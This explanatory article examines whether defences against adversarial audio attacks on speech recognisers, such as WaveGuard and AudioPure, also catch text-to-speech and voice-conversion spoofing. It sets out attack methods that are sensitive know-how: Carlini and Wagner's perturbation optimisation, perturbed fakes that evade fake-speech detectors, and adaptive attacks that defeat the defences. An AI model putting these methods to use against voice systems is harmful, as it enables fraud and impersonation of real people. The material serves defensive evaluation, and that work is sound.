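# Do defences against adversarial attacks on speech recognition also stop text-to-speech and voice conversion spoofing?

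## Adversarial audio, synthetic speech and the systems they attack

An adversarial attack on speech recognition deliberately alters a recording, usually faintly, so that transcription software writes down the wrong words. Voice spoofing passes off artificial speech, or speech in a converted voice, as the live speech of a real person. Adversarial audio produces a wrong transcript even if the speaker is genuine, whereas a spoofed phone call is transcribed correctly but misrepresents who is speaking.

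The purpose of defences against adversarial audio is to keep transcripts correct. Whether they also give any protection against a cloned voice depends on what each attack puts into a recording and which software makes an error as a result.

### Three models in a voice system

A telephone bank or a smart speaker may run up to three models on the same recording, such as a caller saying "move five hundred pounds to my savings account".

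Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns the recording into text. *SoK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of attacks on speech recognisers, describes the usual steps. The software cuts the digital signal into short overlapping frames and computes how much energy each frame holds at each frequency. An acoustic model, nowadays a neural network, estimates which speech sound or letter each frame contains, and a language model assembles these estimates into probable words.

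A speaker verifier receives the same recording and a claimed identity. It typically reduces the recording to a speaker embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers summarising the voice, and computes a score for how similar this is to an embedding from speech that the real customer supplied earlier. If the score is 0.83 and the bank's threshold is 0.6, the system accepts the caller. Most designs do not use the words spoken to make the decision.

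A fake-speech detector outputs a score for how likely a recording is to be bona fide (genuine human speech) rather than spoofed. It does not assess whose voice it is. Papers use several names for this kind of model. According to King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, "countermeasure" implies that the attack targets an automatic system such as a speaker verifier, and "deepfake detector" implies that it targets a human listener, though current countermeasures are essentially deepfake detectors.

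Many products have only one or two of these models. In *Sok*, a survey of voice-controlled systems, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers often study recognisers and verifiers in isolation even though many systems contain both. They add that designers often tailor a defence to one type of attack, which makes it hard to choose a combination of defences that covers the other types.

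### Adversarial examples against a speech recogniser

Let x be a recording and C(x) the transcript that a recogniser produces from it. An adversarial example is a second recording, x + d, where d is a perturbation that the attacker keeps below some size limit. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a phrase t and looks for a d such that C(x + d) = t. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any transcript that is sufficiently wrong. A person who plays x + d should still hear what was in x.

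The best-known early demonstration is *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which attacked Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser. DeepSpeech processes 50 frames per second of audio and gives each frame a probability for every letter, a space and a "blank" symbol. To turn frames into text, the software merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so the sequence a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb". Many frame sequences can reduce to the same phrase, so the probability of a phrase is the sum of the probabilities of those sequences. The loss L(x, t) is the negative logarithm of this sum for phrase t given recording x, so a smaller loss means a more probable phrase.

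Developers use this loss to train the recogniser, adjusting the network while the recordings stay fixed. The attack reverses the arrangement. It holds the network fixed and adjusts the recording, solving

minimise ‖d‖² + c · L(x + d, t), subject to dB(d) − dB(x) ≤ τ

where c sets the balance between a quiet perturbation and a successful one, and τ caps the loudness of d relative to x in decibels. Carlini and Wagner began with a generous cap, found a perturbation that worked, lowered the cap and resumed, until they could find no further solution. At each step they computed gradients through the whole recogniser, including the stage that extracts frequencies, to learn how each audio sample should change.

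Carlini and Wagner tried this on the first 100 test recordings of Common Voice, a public speech collection, with ten randomly chosen wrong phrases for each. Every attempt produced a transcript that matched the target phrase exactly. On average, d had a loudness of −31 dB relative to the speech, so its largest sample was about 3 per cent as large as the largest sample in x. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. A refined loss lowered the mean to −38 dB, but its guarantee covered only the simplest way of decoding the frame probabilities into text. The same method could make five-second clips of classical music transcribe as speech, at −20 dB, and could hide real speech by making silence the target.

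The attackers in these experiments had two advantages. They had complete knowledge of the model (a "white-box" attack), and they passed the file straight to the recogniser, with no loudspeaker, room or microphone in between. Researchers disagreed for some time about how well perturbations transfer from one recogniser to another. Chen and colleagues cite another survey, which found that such transfer attacks almost always fail, but report that in their own experiments, examples made with DeepSpeech also worked on Microsoft's commercial Bing recogniser. They attribute the earlier failures to examples in which the features of the target phrase were too weak.

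Whatever the range of d, the attacker calculates it from a particular model's outputs, and the same method works against other models. Replacing the transcript loss with a speaker verifier's similarity score produces a perturbation that changes the apparent speaker and may leave the words unchanged.

### How text-to-speech and voice conversion make a voice

Text-to-speech (TTS) generates speech from written text. King describes most mature systems as a three-stage pipeline. A front end turns the text into something pronounceable, so that "£1.99" becomes "one pound ninety nine". An acoustic model then predicts acoustic features. In many systems these are a mel spectrogram, a grid of how much energy the speech should have in each frequency band (typically 80 bands) at each moment. A vocoder converts the spectrogram into a waveform, commonly at 24,000 samples per second.

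To speak in a chosen person's voice, the acoustic model needs a description of that voice. This can be a speaker embedding, sometimes taken from a speaker verification model. Newer systems instead use a few seconds of the person's speech as a prompt, which the model continues in the same voice with new words. In the most recent systems, a language model generates discrete audio codes instead of a spectrogram, and the decoder of an audio compression system replaces the vocoder in turning them into a waveform.

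Voice conversion makes a recording of one person, the source speaker, sound like another, the target speaker. An encoder extracts what the source speaker said and discards as much information as it can about who said it. A decoder then generates the same utterance from that content and a representation of the target speaker, and a vocoder or codec produces the waveform. The encoder is usually a form of speech recognition, either an explicit recogniser that stops just before producing written words or a network that has learned similar representations from untranscribed speech. The encoder never separates content from speaker perfectly. King notes that traces of the source speaker can leak into the output, and that every such system works better for some pairs of speakers than for others.

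Neither text-to-speech (TTS) nor voice conversion involves computing a perturbation against the recogniser, verifier or detector that will later receive the audio. Developers train the generator to produce speech that resembles natural speech, and an attacker can use it without knowing anything about the target system. In the notation used above, a TTS recording is not a clean x with a small d added, so no genuine recording can be recovered by subtracting d. Voice conversion does start from an original, the source speaker's recording, but the system regenerates the entire waveform, and the difference between input and output is large.

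In papers on vocoders, "adversarial" often refers to a training method in which a second network tries to tell generated audio from real audio, and the vocoder improves by making that harder. This produces a generally better vocoder. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is a change to one recording, intended to change one model's decision about it.

Synthetic speech can deceive a speaker verifier simply because it has the properties the verifier measures. King recounts that early statistical synthesisers sounded poor by modern standards but fooled verifiers very successfully, because the two technologies modelled the voice in much the same way. Today's speaker embeddings still depend mostly on low-level acoustic cues related to the speaker's vocal tract, and generally miss accent and personal habits of intonation. A clone can therefore get a person's speaking style wrong and still score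 well.

Synthetic speech is easy for a recogniser to transcribe. Developers routinely run it through ASR to check that it is intelligible, and in the 2020 round of the Blizzard Challenge, a long-running evaluation of TTS systems, four entries were as intelligible as recorded human speech. If a TTS system misreads "Wed 1st" as "wed first", a recogniser that transcribes "wed first" is correct.

In November 2026 federal prosecutors in New York announced an indictment against three people over an alleged scheme to steal about $129 million from companies around the world. Court documents summarised in ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) describe emails to accounting departments that purported to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. Phone or video calls followed, in which the defendants allegedly used AI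 to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes face. The employee was then supposed to contact a lawyer at a major firm, whom the group also impersonated, and who gave instructions to wire the money. No court has yet tried the charges; the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) listed arrests in Spain and the United Kingdom, with extradition requests pending. If this account is right, a perfect transcript of every call would not have exposed the fraud.

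### What a fake-speech detector relies on

Generated speech contains traces of how it was made. A modern vocoder can rebuild the waveform of a real recording from its spectrogram so well that ordinary listeners notice no difference. In a TTS system, however, an acoustic model predicts the spectrogram, and its predictions deviate from the spectrograms of real speech. King concludes that all synthetic speech waveforms contain telltale artefacts, audible or not.

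What these artefacts are depends on the generator. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) assigns a separate small network to each of five kinds:

- pitch that moves inconsistently over time, as in older systems that splice recorded fragments together
- spectra that are too smooth, a product of statistical models that average over many examples
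- degraded phase (the alignment in time of the signal's component waves), from vocoders that do not model it
- energy that rises and falls inconsistently
- faint tones that neural vocoders introduce

The standard features for speech recognition keep the magnitude of each frequency and drop the phase, to which human hearing is also less sensitive. A recogniser built on these features therefore discards some of the evidence that a spoofing detector can use, and a defence that leaves the recogniser's transcripts intact may still have altered the phase, even heavily.

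Many current detectors take a large network that has learned general representations of speech from unlabelled audio and train it further on bona fide and spoofed recordings, rather than starting from a list of artefacts. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) fine-tunes one such network, XLS-R, which learned from 436,000 hours of speech in many languages. The paper also cites earlier evidence that lower layers respond to acoustic anomalies such as vocoder noise and breaks in phase, while higher layers respond to more abstract flaws such as unnatural intonation. El Kheir, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Two Views, One Truth*, combine learned representations with hand-designed spectral features, arguing that either alone tends to overfit to known methods of forgery.

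Overfitting is a persistent problem for these models. A detector learns whatever separates the two classes in its training data, which may have little to do with speech. King reports that almost all the detectors in the 2021 round of ASVspoof, the field's main public competition, depended on artefacts in the parts of recordings where nobody was speaking. A new generator may leave different artefacts, or weaker versions of the same ones. *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (2026) warns that strong results on one benchmark do not ensure reliability on recordings from elsewhere.

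### The equal error rate

Every detector also labels some genuine speech as fake, so the percentage of fakes it catches means little on its own. The usual summary is the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the percentage of bona fide recordings rejected equals the percentage of spoofed recordings accepted. Suppose a detector gives each recording a score between 0 (spoofed) and 1 (bona fide), and a tester runs it on 1,000 bona fide and 200 spoofed recordings. With the threshold at 0.7, the detector rejects 90 bona fide recordings (9 per cent) and accepts 4 spoofed ones (2 per cent). Lowering the threshold to 0.3 reduces false rejections to 10 (1 per cent) but raises false acceptances to 24 (12 per cent). At 0.5, there are 50 false rejections and 10 false acceptances. Both rates are then 5 per cent, so the EER is 5 per cent.

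A lower EER is better, and random guessing gives 50 per cent. The two error rates are equal at the EER, but the numbers of errors usually differ. Speaker verifiers also have an EER, measured with impostors instead of fakes. In both cases, the tester finds the threshold after the test, using the correct labels. A bank has to set its threshold beforehand, so its actual error rates can be quite different from the EER.

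### Fakes that carry a perturbation

An attacker can combine the two techniques by generating a fake, s, in the victim's voice and then computing a perturbation d such that the fake-speech detector scores s + d as bona fide. The result is a perturbed fake, whereas TTS or voice conversion output without such a perturbation is an unperturbed fake. The attacker has more constraints to satisfy than Carlini and Wagner did, since d must change the detector's score while preserving the resemblance to the victim that the speaker verifier relies on, although it does not have to change the words.

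*Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (2025) cites 2023 work by Kawa and colleagues on defending detectors against this attack, and 2025 work by Farooq and colleagues on perturbations that transfer between detectors. Some recent collections of fake speech also include adversarial attacks.

Transfer is harder to judge for perturbed fakes, because they are spoofed speech that also contains the kind of computed change a speech recognition defence is designed to counter. A defence might remove d and so restore the detector's original result for s, but the fake still gets through if the detector would have missed s anyway.

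| Attack | What is false about the audio | Which model gives the wrong output | Is there a perturbation? | Is the transcript correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example against ASR | The words that the software reads from it; the speaker may be genuine | Speech recogniser | Yes, computed against a recogniser | No |
| Unperturbed fake | Who is speaking, or that a person is speaking at all | Speaker verifier, and the fake-speech detector if it misses the traces of synthesis | No | Yes |
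| Perturbed fake | Who is speaking, or that a person is speaking at all | Fake-speech detector, because of the perturbation; speaker verifier, because of the cloned voice | Yes, computed against a fake-speech detector | Normally yes |

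## What it could mean for a speech recognition defence to stop spoofing

A supplier who describes a speech recognition defence as "protection against voice spoofing" could be promising any of four things, each of which requires a different output and fails in a different way. The defence might flag cloned voices by itself. It might keep a separate fake-speech detector working when an attacker tries to fool that detector, or it might merely not make the detector worse. Finally, it might make voices harder to clone.

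### Four claims

| Claim | Attacker's goal | What the defence must output | A result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The defence flags unperturbed fakes | To pass off cloned or converted speech as a real person's, with nothing added to it | A verdict on each recording: accept or flag | The defence flags fakes no more often than comparable bona fide speech |
| B. The defence keeps a fake-speech detector working when fakes are perturbed | To make the detector accept a fake that it would otherwise catch | A cleaned recording for the detector, or a warning that someone has perturbed the recording | As many perturbed fakes get through with the defence as without it |
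| C. The defence can run ahead of a fake-speech detector without making it worse on ordinary speech | To get an ordinary fake past the detector, with no special effort against the defence | A recording that keeps the traces of synthesis if it is fake, and still passes as bona fide if it is real | The detector makes clearly more errors on unperturbed recordings once the defence is running |
| D. The defence helps stop a voice from being cloned | To make a convincing clone from recordings of the victim | A version of the victim's recording that sounds normal but that cloning software copies badly | Speaker verifiers match the clones to the victim as often as they match clones made from unprotected recordings |

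Claim A is probably what a buyer has in mind. Such a defence would have to stop the attack that He, Kundu and Ahamad (2024) describe in *Evaluating Synthetic Command Attacks on Smart Voice Assistants*. They asked whether a small amount of unrelated speech from an authorised user was enough to synthesise commands for an assistant like Amazon Alexa when applications obey only authorised voices. Even simple concatenative synthesis, which joins recorded fragments, got the assistant to perform sensitive operations. A tester also needs the defence's results on genuine speech, because a defence that flags 300 of 1,000 fakes and 300 of 1,000 genuine commands is no better than chance at telling them apart.

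To test claim B, the tester needs to know how the detector classified the fakes before the attack. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) accounted for this by perturbing only fakes that the detector had classified correctly, 600 of them in the main test. Their results therefore show how well a defence restores those correct classifications, but not how many fakes the detector would have missed without an attack.

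A defence that does nothing satisfies claim C, so meeting C is necessary for using a defence but provides no protection in itself. But if most fakes that reach a bank carry no perturbation, a defence that helps the detector catch the few perturbed ones but blurs the traces in the rest could let more fraud through. Kayhan and Yan require a defence to restore detection of perturbed fakes (claim B), and to preserve the traces in ordinary fakes and keep bona fide speech correctly classified (together, claim C). They call these requirements "competing" because stronger processing removes more of both the perturbation and the traces.

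Claim D reverses the roles, because the potential victim adds the perturbation. Speakers add these protective perturbations to their own recordings so that cloning software copies their voices badly. *FreeTalk* (2025) presents one such tool and tests it with four speech synthesis models and four speaker verifiers. It counts the tool as successful when the verifiers no longer match the clone to the original speaker. *De-AntiFake* (2025) describes protective perturbations as, in effect, adversarial attacks on cloning software, which existing purification methods might therefore remove. Under claim D, a purifier would probably do harm, because removing the perturbation would help the cloner.

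### The scope that designers of speech recognition defences claim

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, present a defence that flags a recording if its transcript changes too much after mild audio processing. In their threat model, the attacker wants a wrong transcript and wants the perturbation to stay imperceptible. They define an adversarial example x_adv by two conditions on an original recording x:

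CER(C(x), C(x_adv)) > t and δ(x, x_adv) < ε

C(x) is again the transcript, δ measures how distorted the audio is, and t and ε are limits. CER, the character error rate, is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one.

Hussain and colleagues' definition excludes both unperturbed fakes and fakes perturbed to fool a detector. An unperturbed fake has no original x, and if the fake itself is taken as x, the distortion and the character error rate are both zero. For a perturbed fake, the original is the fake before perturbation, and the distortion is small, but the transcript normally stays the same, so it fails the first condition.

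The stated scope of AudioPure is less clear. This purifier adds a little noise to a recording, then uses a generative model to remove the noise and the adversarial perturbation together. In *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested it on speech command recognition, in which the software picks one command from a limited vocabulary. They describe it as applicable to keyword spotting and speech recognition, but their abstract states that it "can be directly applied to any pretrained classifier". That would include a fake-speech detector, which could take AudioPure's output as its input because AudioPure turns one waveform into another. This compatibility does not establish claim B, because the experiments measured accuracy only on spoken commands.

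The survey of speech recogniser security by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) excludes attacks and defences in speaker verification because it treats that as a different task. Even against attacks on transcripts, defences usually cover less than the term "adversarial audio" suggests. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* that WaveGuard, AudioPure and similar defences, designed mostly for perturbations added to a waveform, are generally much less effective when a vocoder has generated the attack audio.

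### What transfers: the trained defence, the method or the idea

A speech recognition defence could help against spoofing in three ways. The trained defence could work unchanged, with its published weights, settings and threshold. The method could work after someone retrains or retunes it on real and fake speech. Or only the general idea could carry over. A company that already runs a defence in front of its recogniser, and hopes it will also stop spoofing without further work, needs the trained defence to work unchanged.

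Kayhan and Yan tested nine existing defences, including WaveGuard and WavePurifier (a purifier developed for speech recognition), by placing them in front of three fake-speech detectors. From WaveGuard they took three audio transformations, including quantisation (rounding each sample to a coarser scale), and gave the transformed audio to the detector. They left out the comparison of transcripts that WaveGuard uses to reach its verdict. They kept WavePurifier's processing scheme but ran it with their own purification model, which they had trained on 55,001 spectrogram excerpts from bona fide and spoofed speech. Their results are therefore evidence about simple transformations and a retrained version of WavePurifier, and do not show whether the complete WaveGuard method works against deepfakes.

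Terminology adds to the risk. Kayhan and Yan class an ordinary deepfake as "benign", because nobody has perturbed it, and they set their defence's flagging threshold to let such recordings pass to the detector unchanged. Running with a detector called AASIST, the defence flagged 93.0 per cent of adversarial inputs and 5.1 per cent of benign ones. Someone looking for evidence on claim A might wrongly assume that the adversarial group includes ordinary deepfakes.

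Later papers also sometimes describe a defence differently from the paper that introduced it. *De-AntiFake* lists WaveGuard's transformations under adversarial purification, which aims to restore clean audio. Hussain and colleagues state that WaveGuard's goal is to detect adversarial audio, not to recover the original transcript, although they did measure how well the transformations recovered it and found that results varied by attack. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes AudioPure as a defence for speech emotion classification, but Wu and colleagues tested it on spoken commands. A reader who relied on such summaries could believe a defence works on tasks its designers never tried.

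The general idea of learning from what a cleaning step removes has more plausibly carried over to spoofing detection. *Amplifying Artifacts with Speech Enhancement in Voice Anti-spoofing* (2025) adds noise to a recording, runs speech enhancement software on it, and adds whatever the software removed back to the recording before passing it to a fake-speech detector. The method assumes that enhancement removes traces of synthesis along with the noise. If so, the idea behind purification can help a detector, but an ordinary purifier, which discards what it removes, would deprive the detector of evidence.

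### Reasons to expect some transfer

Wu and colleagues argue that purification methods can handle diverse threats because they don't need to be trained on predefined adversarial examples. A purifier that was not trained on attacks against a recogniser might work equally well when the perturbation targets a fake-speech detector. This is a reasonable argument for claim B, but it doesn't support claim A, because all the threats it covers are perturbations.

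A purifier still needs a model of clean audio, even though it may not need a model of the attack. According to Kayhan and Yan, earlier speech recognition purifiers learned this model from natural speech alone. When the input is a perturbed fake, a purifier should remove the perturbation and keep the traces of synthesis, but a model of natural speech could make the fake resemble genuine speech. Kayhan and Yan therefore included spoofed speech in the training data. Choosing a purifier's settings also tends to involve knowledge of attacks. Kayhan and Yan chose the strength of purification using development recordings that carried the same three types of attack as the test recordings. Some purifiers for speaker verification also need attacks for training. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor* mentions one, DAP, that requires adversarial audio on a large scale.

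A broader argument is that perturbed and synthetic audio both depart from natural speech, so a sufficiently good test of naturalness should catch both. But they depart from it for unrelated reasons. A perturbation targets a particular model. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) classes synthetic speech as spoofed because of the mechanism that generated it. Some traces of that mechanism are inherent in synthesis, such as phase anomalies from a vocoder, and others are specific to one production pipeline, such as the way it adjusts peak volume. WaveGuard measures whether a transcript is stable rather than looking for either kind of trace, and an unnatural recording can have a perfectly stable transcript. The argument would be stronger for a defence that scored naturalness, but that defence would be close to a fake-speech detector.

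Both kinds of attack also arrive by the same microphone or phone line, so one module at the entrance can examine all the incoming audio, but that doesn't enable it to recognise spoofed speech. A partial exception is the type of defence that checks whether a sound comes from a live human or a loudspeaker, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues cover in their survey. Such a check could stop a cloned command played in someone's kitchen, which matters because He and colleagues launched their attack from compromised devices near the assistant. The check detects playback, whatever the voice, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that it works only at short range. It also can't stop a fake that the attacker feeds digitally into a call.

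### Reasons to doubt it

The simplest objection is that an unperturbed fake contains no perturbation to find. This is a strong objection to claim A, but it doesn't apply to claim B, where the perturbation exists by definition. It doesn't disprove claim A, because processing might change fakes more than real speech, as *Amplifying Artifacts* hypothesises about speech enhancement. But it removes the original reason for expecting the defence to react, so anyone who still expects a reaction needs to give another reason and measure the reaction.

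The boundary between the two claims is also less firm than it looks. *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (Cui, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) shows that developers can train a speech generator to evade detectors directly, with no perturbation added afterwards. The equal error rate of one detector not used in the training rose from 0.85 to 23.26 per cent. Such a fake can evade detectors as a perturbed one does, but it has no cleaner version for a purifier to restore.

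A second difficulty for defences that judge a recording by its transcript is that fake speech is normally transcribed correctly. *LLaDA-TTS* (2026) reports that on a public benchmark with 1,088 English test utterances, the recogniser Whisper got 2.14 per cent of words wrong in human recordings and between 1.96 and 2.25 per cent in the output of four synthesis systems. Synthetic speech can even be easier to transcribe than real speech, and *Synthetic Twins* (2026), a study of Turkish speech recognition, found that adding noise or imitating the real recording channel corrects for this. If clones are cleaner than calls from a busy street, a transcript-based defence might flag genuine callers more often than fake ones. This is an inference, and the transcript of a fake could still change when the defence processes the audio. Testing it would require comparing flag rates on real and fake speech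 recorded under the same conditions.

The objection most relevant to claim C is that a speech recognition defence may discard fine detail that a spoofing detector needs. Designers tune these defences to keep the words, and Kayhan and Yan warn that purification which improves recognition can remove this evidence. In *Listening Between the Lines*, Salvi, Balcha and colleagues (2024) give an idea of how much of it lies outside the words. They used software to split each recording into speech and background noise, then trained one detector on the whole recording, one on the speech and one on the background. They compared the detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real recording (0.5 is chance). The background-only detector scored 0.93, against 0.87 for the whole recording and 0.86 for speech alone. On FakeOrReal, a collection not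 used to train any of the detectors, the background-only detector reached a balanced accuracy of 0.71 and the other two were close to chance.

A filter that kept every word but silenced the background would have removed the better evidence of spoofing. MP3 compression, which mainly affects high frequencies and non-speech sound, cut the background-only detector's accuracy by 15 per cent and barely affected the speech-only detector. But these results do not show that a defence must ruin detection. With different separation software, the background-only detector's advantage shrank to 0.90 against 0.89 for the speech-only detector, and with either software the speech alone held plenty of usable evidence. The damage will depend on the defence's strength and on which traces the detector has learned to use.

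The closest precedent for this kind of transfer comes from speaker recognition, where the attack is still a perturbation and only the model under attack is different. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) argue that conclusions from speech recognition cannot be assumed to carry over, because a speech recogniser is designed to ignore differences between speakers, while a speaker recogniser treats differences between speech sounds as noise. They tested 22 audio transformations, some of them borrowed from speech recognition defences, against seven attacks, and several of their findings disagreed with earlier ones from image and speech recognition. Changing the task was enough to change the results, and unperturbed fakes change the type of attack as well.

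## Defences that flag audio whose transcript or speaker score is unstable

A purifier cannot satisfy claim A on its own, because it only cleans the audio and another model must classify it. Detectors of adversarial audio classify it themselves, so they are the speech recognition defences most likely to flag a cloned voice unaided. Several of them measure how much the transcript or speaker score changes when the audio is slightly altered. An adversarial perturbation is finely tuned to one model, so a little added noise or compression tends to spoil it. The same treatment barely changes the output for ordinary speech, so a large change is a sign of tampering.

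These detectors would catch a cloned voice only if the model's output were less stable on synthetic speech than on genuine speech. The papers that introduced them tested them on perturbed recordings, so their behaviour on unperturbed fakes has to be inferred, although one measurement comes fairly close to testing it directly.

### Two transcripts of the same recording

WaveGuard applies the stability test to transcripts. The recogniser transcribes the recording x and then g(x), a version that a transform g has slightly altered. WaveGuard flags the recording if the character error rate between the two transcripts exceeds a threshold t:

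CER(C(x), C(g(x))) > t

The defence works without a correct transcript, because it uses the first transcript as the reference, and without retraining the recogniser. It does require a second transcription, which can run in parallel with the first, and extra time for the transform. On the processor that Hussain and colleagues used, DeepSpeech took about 2.5 seconds per file and the transforms took between 0.001 and 0.8 seconds.

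They tried five transforms, one at a time:

- Quantisation rounds every sample to a 6-bit scale.
- Downsampling cuts the recording from 16,000 samples per second to 6,000, then fills the gaps by interpolation.
- Filtering turns down frequencies far below and far above the recording's typical centre frequency.
- Mel inversion reduces the recording to a mel spectrogram with 80 bands, discards the phase, and rebuilds a waveform with estimated phase.
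- Linear predictive coding (LPC) models the vocal tract as a filter and rebuilds the speech by feeding random noise through that filter.

LPC treats each sample as a weighted sum of earlier ones plus a remainder:

x(n) = a₁x(n−1) + a₂x(n−2) + … + a₂₀x(n−20) + e(n)

The weights a₁ to a₂₀ describe the shape of the vocal tract during a 25-millisecond window, and e(n) is the sound source that excites the tract. WaveGuard keeps the weights and replaces e(n) with noise.

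Each transform needs tuning. A mild setting leaves the perturbation working, and a harsh one changes the transcripts of ordinary speech as well.

The main test used 100 Common Voice recordings for each of four attacks. Three were targeted attacks, which try to produce a chosen transcript: Carlini and Wagner's, one that hides the perturbation beneath louder sounds, and a variant designed to survive room echo. The fourth used a "universal" perturbation, a single piece of noise that garbles the transcript of almost any speech it is added to. The AUC here is the chance that an adversarial recording has a higher character error rate than an ordinary one. Across the transforms, it was 0.99 to 1.00 for the targeted attacks, except for quantisation against the echo-resistant attack (0.93), and 0.91 to 0.97 for the universal perturbation. Hussain and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that a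 universal perturbation only distorts the original transcript and does not push it towards a very different phrase.

*Catch Me If You Can* (Wu and Rajan, 2022) describes an attack that relies even less on finely computed noise. It amplifies or deletes sounds that people cannot hear because a louder sound at a nearby frequency masks them. The attack needs no access to the recogniser's internals and does not aim for a particular phrase. WaveGuard was less effective at detecting it than at detecting two earlier attacks. This makes sense if WaveGuard responds to the fragility of a particular kind of attack, since transforming the audio disrupts an attack less when the attack depends less on delicate adjustment.

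### A clone put through the same check

In one of the adversarial recordings from the WaveGuard experiments, a person says "this is no place for you", but the recogniser transcribes it as "hey google". After downsampling, the recogniser transcribes it correctly. The correct transcript has 24 characters, counting spaces, and "hey google" has 10, so turning the second into the first takes at least 14 insertions. The character error rate between the two transcripts is at least 14/24, or about 0.58.

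Suppose a fraudster calls a bank with a clone of a customer's voice saying "transfer five hundred pounds". The recogniser transcribes the call correctly, but after downsampling it writes "transfer five hundred bounds". That is one edit in 28 characters, a rate of about 0.04. Any threshold between 0.04 and 0.58 flags the first recording and passes the clone.

The bank could lower its threshold to 0.03, but then it would flag every genuine caller whose transcript of similar length changed by a single letter. Since most callers are honest, a detector needs a very low false alarm rate to be usable, as Hussain and colleagues point out. WaveGuard caught nearly all of the first two targeted attacks with no false alarms, because the transforms changed the transcripts of adversarial speech far more than those of ordinary speech. All five transforms left the transcript of one ordinary recording, "i'm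 sure i don't know what you're talking about", unchanged.

The clone in this example is invented, and a real one might do worse against WaveGuard. Badly synthesised speech can contain a word that the recogniser only just gets right, and a transform could change how that word is transcribed. WaveGuard might therefore flag some crude fakes. But genuine speech on a bad line can contain such words too. A fraudster who wants a voice system to follow a command also has good reason to make the words clear, which would probably make the fake harder for WaveGuard to catch.

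### An attacker who knows about the transform

The WaveGuard experiments also included an adaptive attacker, who knows which transform the defence uses. This attacker looks for a perturbation d that makes the recogniser write the chosen phrase p both before and after the transform, by solving

minimise c · ‖d‖² + c₁ · L(x + d, p) + c₂ · L(g(x + d), p), subject to |d| < ε

L is the transcript loss from Carlini and Wagner's attack. The constants c, c₁ and c₂ are weights, and ε caps the change to any single sample. Sample values range from −32,768 to 32,767, and attacks on an undefended recogniser succeeded with perturbations whose peak averaged 81.

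| Transform | AUC against Carlini and Wagner's original attack | AUC against the adaptive attack, with ε = 500 | Mean peak of the perturbation that broke the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1.00 | 0.45 | 92 |
| Quantisation | 0.99 | 0.11 | 215 |
| Downsampling | 1.00 | 0.31 | 342 |
| LPC | 1.00 | 0.94 | 2,167 |
| Mel inversion | 1.00 | 0.97 | 2,461 |

"Broke" here means the AUC fell to 0.5 or below. An AUC of 0.11 is worse than guessing because the adversarial recordings now had more stable transcripts than ordinary speech.

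LPC and mel inversion held up because they discard part of the signal, and a perturbation can defeat the check only by changing the part they keep. A mel spectrogram keeps the rough distribution of energy across frequency bands and drops the phase. LPC keeps the filter weights, which carry the phonetic content of speech. To change either of these, the attacker has to change how the recording sounds. With ε at 500, the adaptive attack never produced the exact target phrase after either transform. When it did break them, the perturbation was loud enough for people to notice, at only 15 to 17 decibels quieter than the speech, compared with 45 decibels for the undefended recogniser.

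WaveGuard's strength against adaptive attacks does not help against voice cloning. An adaptive attacker needs a recording that is transcribed as phrase p both before and after the transform. This is hard only because the attacker has to start with a recording in which a person says something else, and that difficulty is what makes WaveGuard a decent defence for transcripts. Someone who synthesises p in the customer's voice can expect both transcripts to be p, with d = 0.

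The most robust transforms may be the least promising against fakes. Many TTS systems produce a mel spectrogram on the way to a waveform, so converting their output back to that format is unlikely to change many words in the transcript. LPC replaces the sound source with noise, which removes the voice's pitch but preserves the words. This discards some of what distinguishes one speaker from another before the second transcript is made. These points are inferences from the design of the transforms, and they do not address whether the transformed audio would help a separate fake-speech detector.

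### Cutting the recording short, or asking a second recogniser

An older check, called temporal dependency, needs no transform. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) observed that speech has continuity over time, which a perturbation may not preserve. The method transcribes the first part of a recording, such as the first half, by itself and compares the result with the same part of the full recording's transcript. The two should agree for ordinary speech, but they often differ for an adversarial recording because the attacker optimised the perturbation to work on the complete file.

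Yang and colleagues transcribed the first half of a recording on its own and compared the result with the first half of the full transcript. If a caller says "transfer five hundred pounds", both come out as something like "transfer five". If a perturbation makes the full recording come out as "open the front door", the first half played alone may not produce "open the" or anything close to it. They measured the disagreement by word error rate, character error rate or the length of the shared beginning. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, they reported an AUC of 0.930 on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and 0.936 on Common Voice.

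They also reported that the check resisted adaptive attacks, but their adaptive tests were incomplete. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined the check in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, along with other published defences, most of them for images. According to Hussain and colleagues, the new attack added the transcripts at several cut-off points to the loss, so that the shortened recordings also gave the right beginning of the target phrase. The attack fooled the detector every time, with very little extra perturbation.

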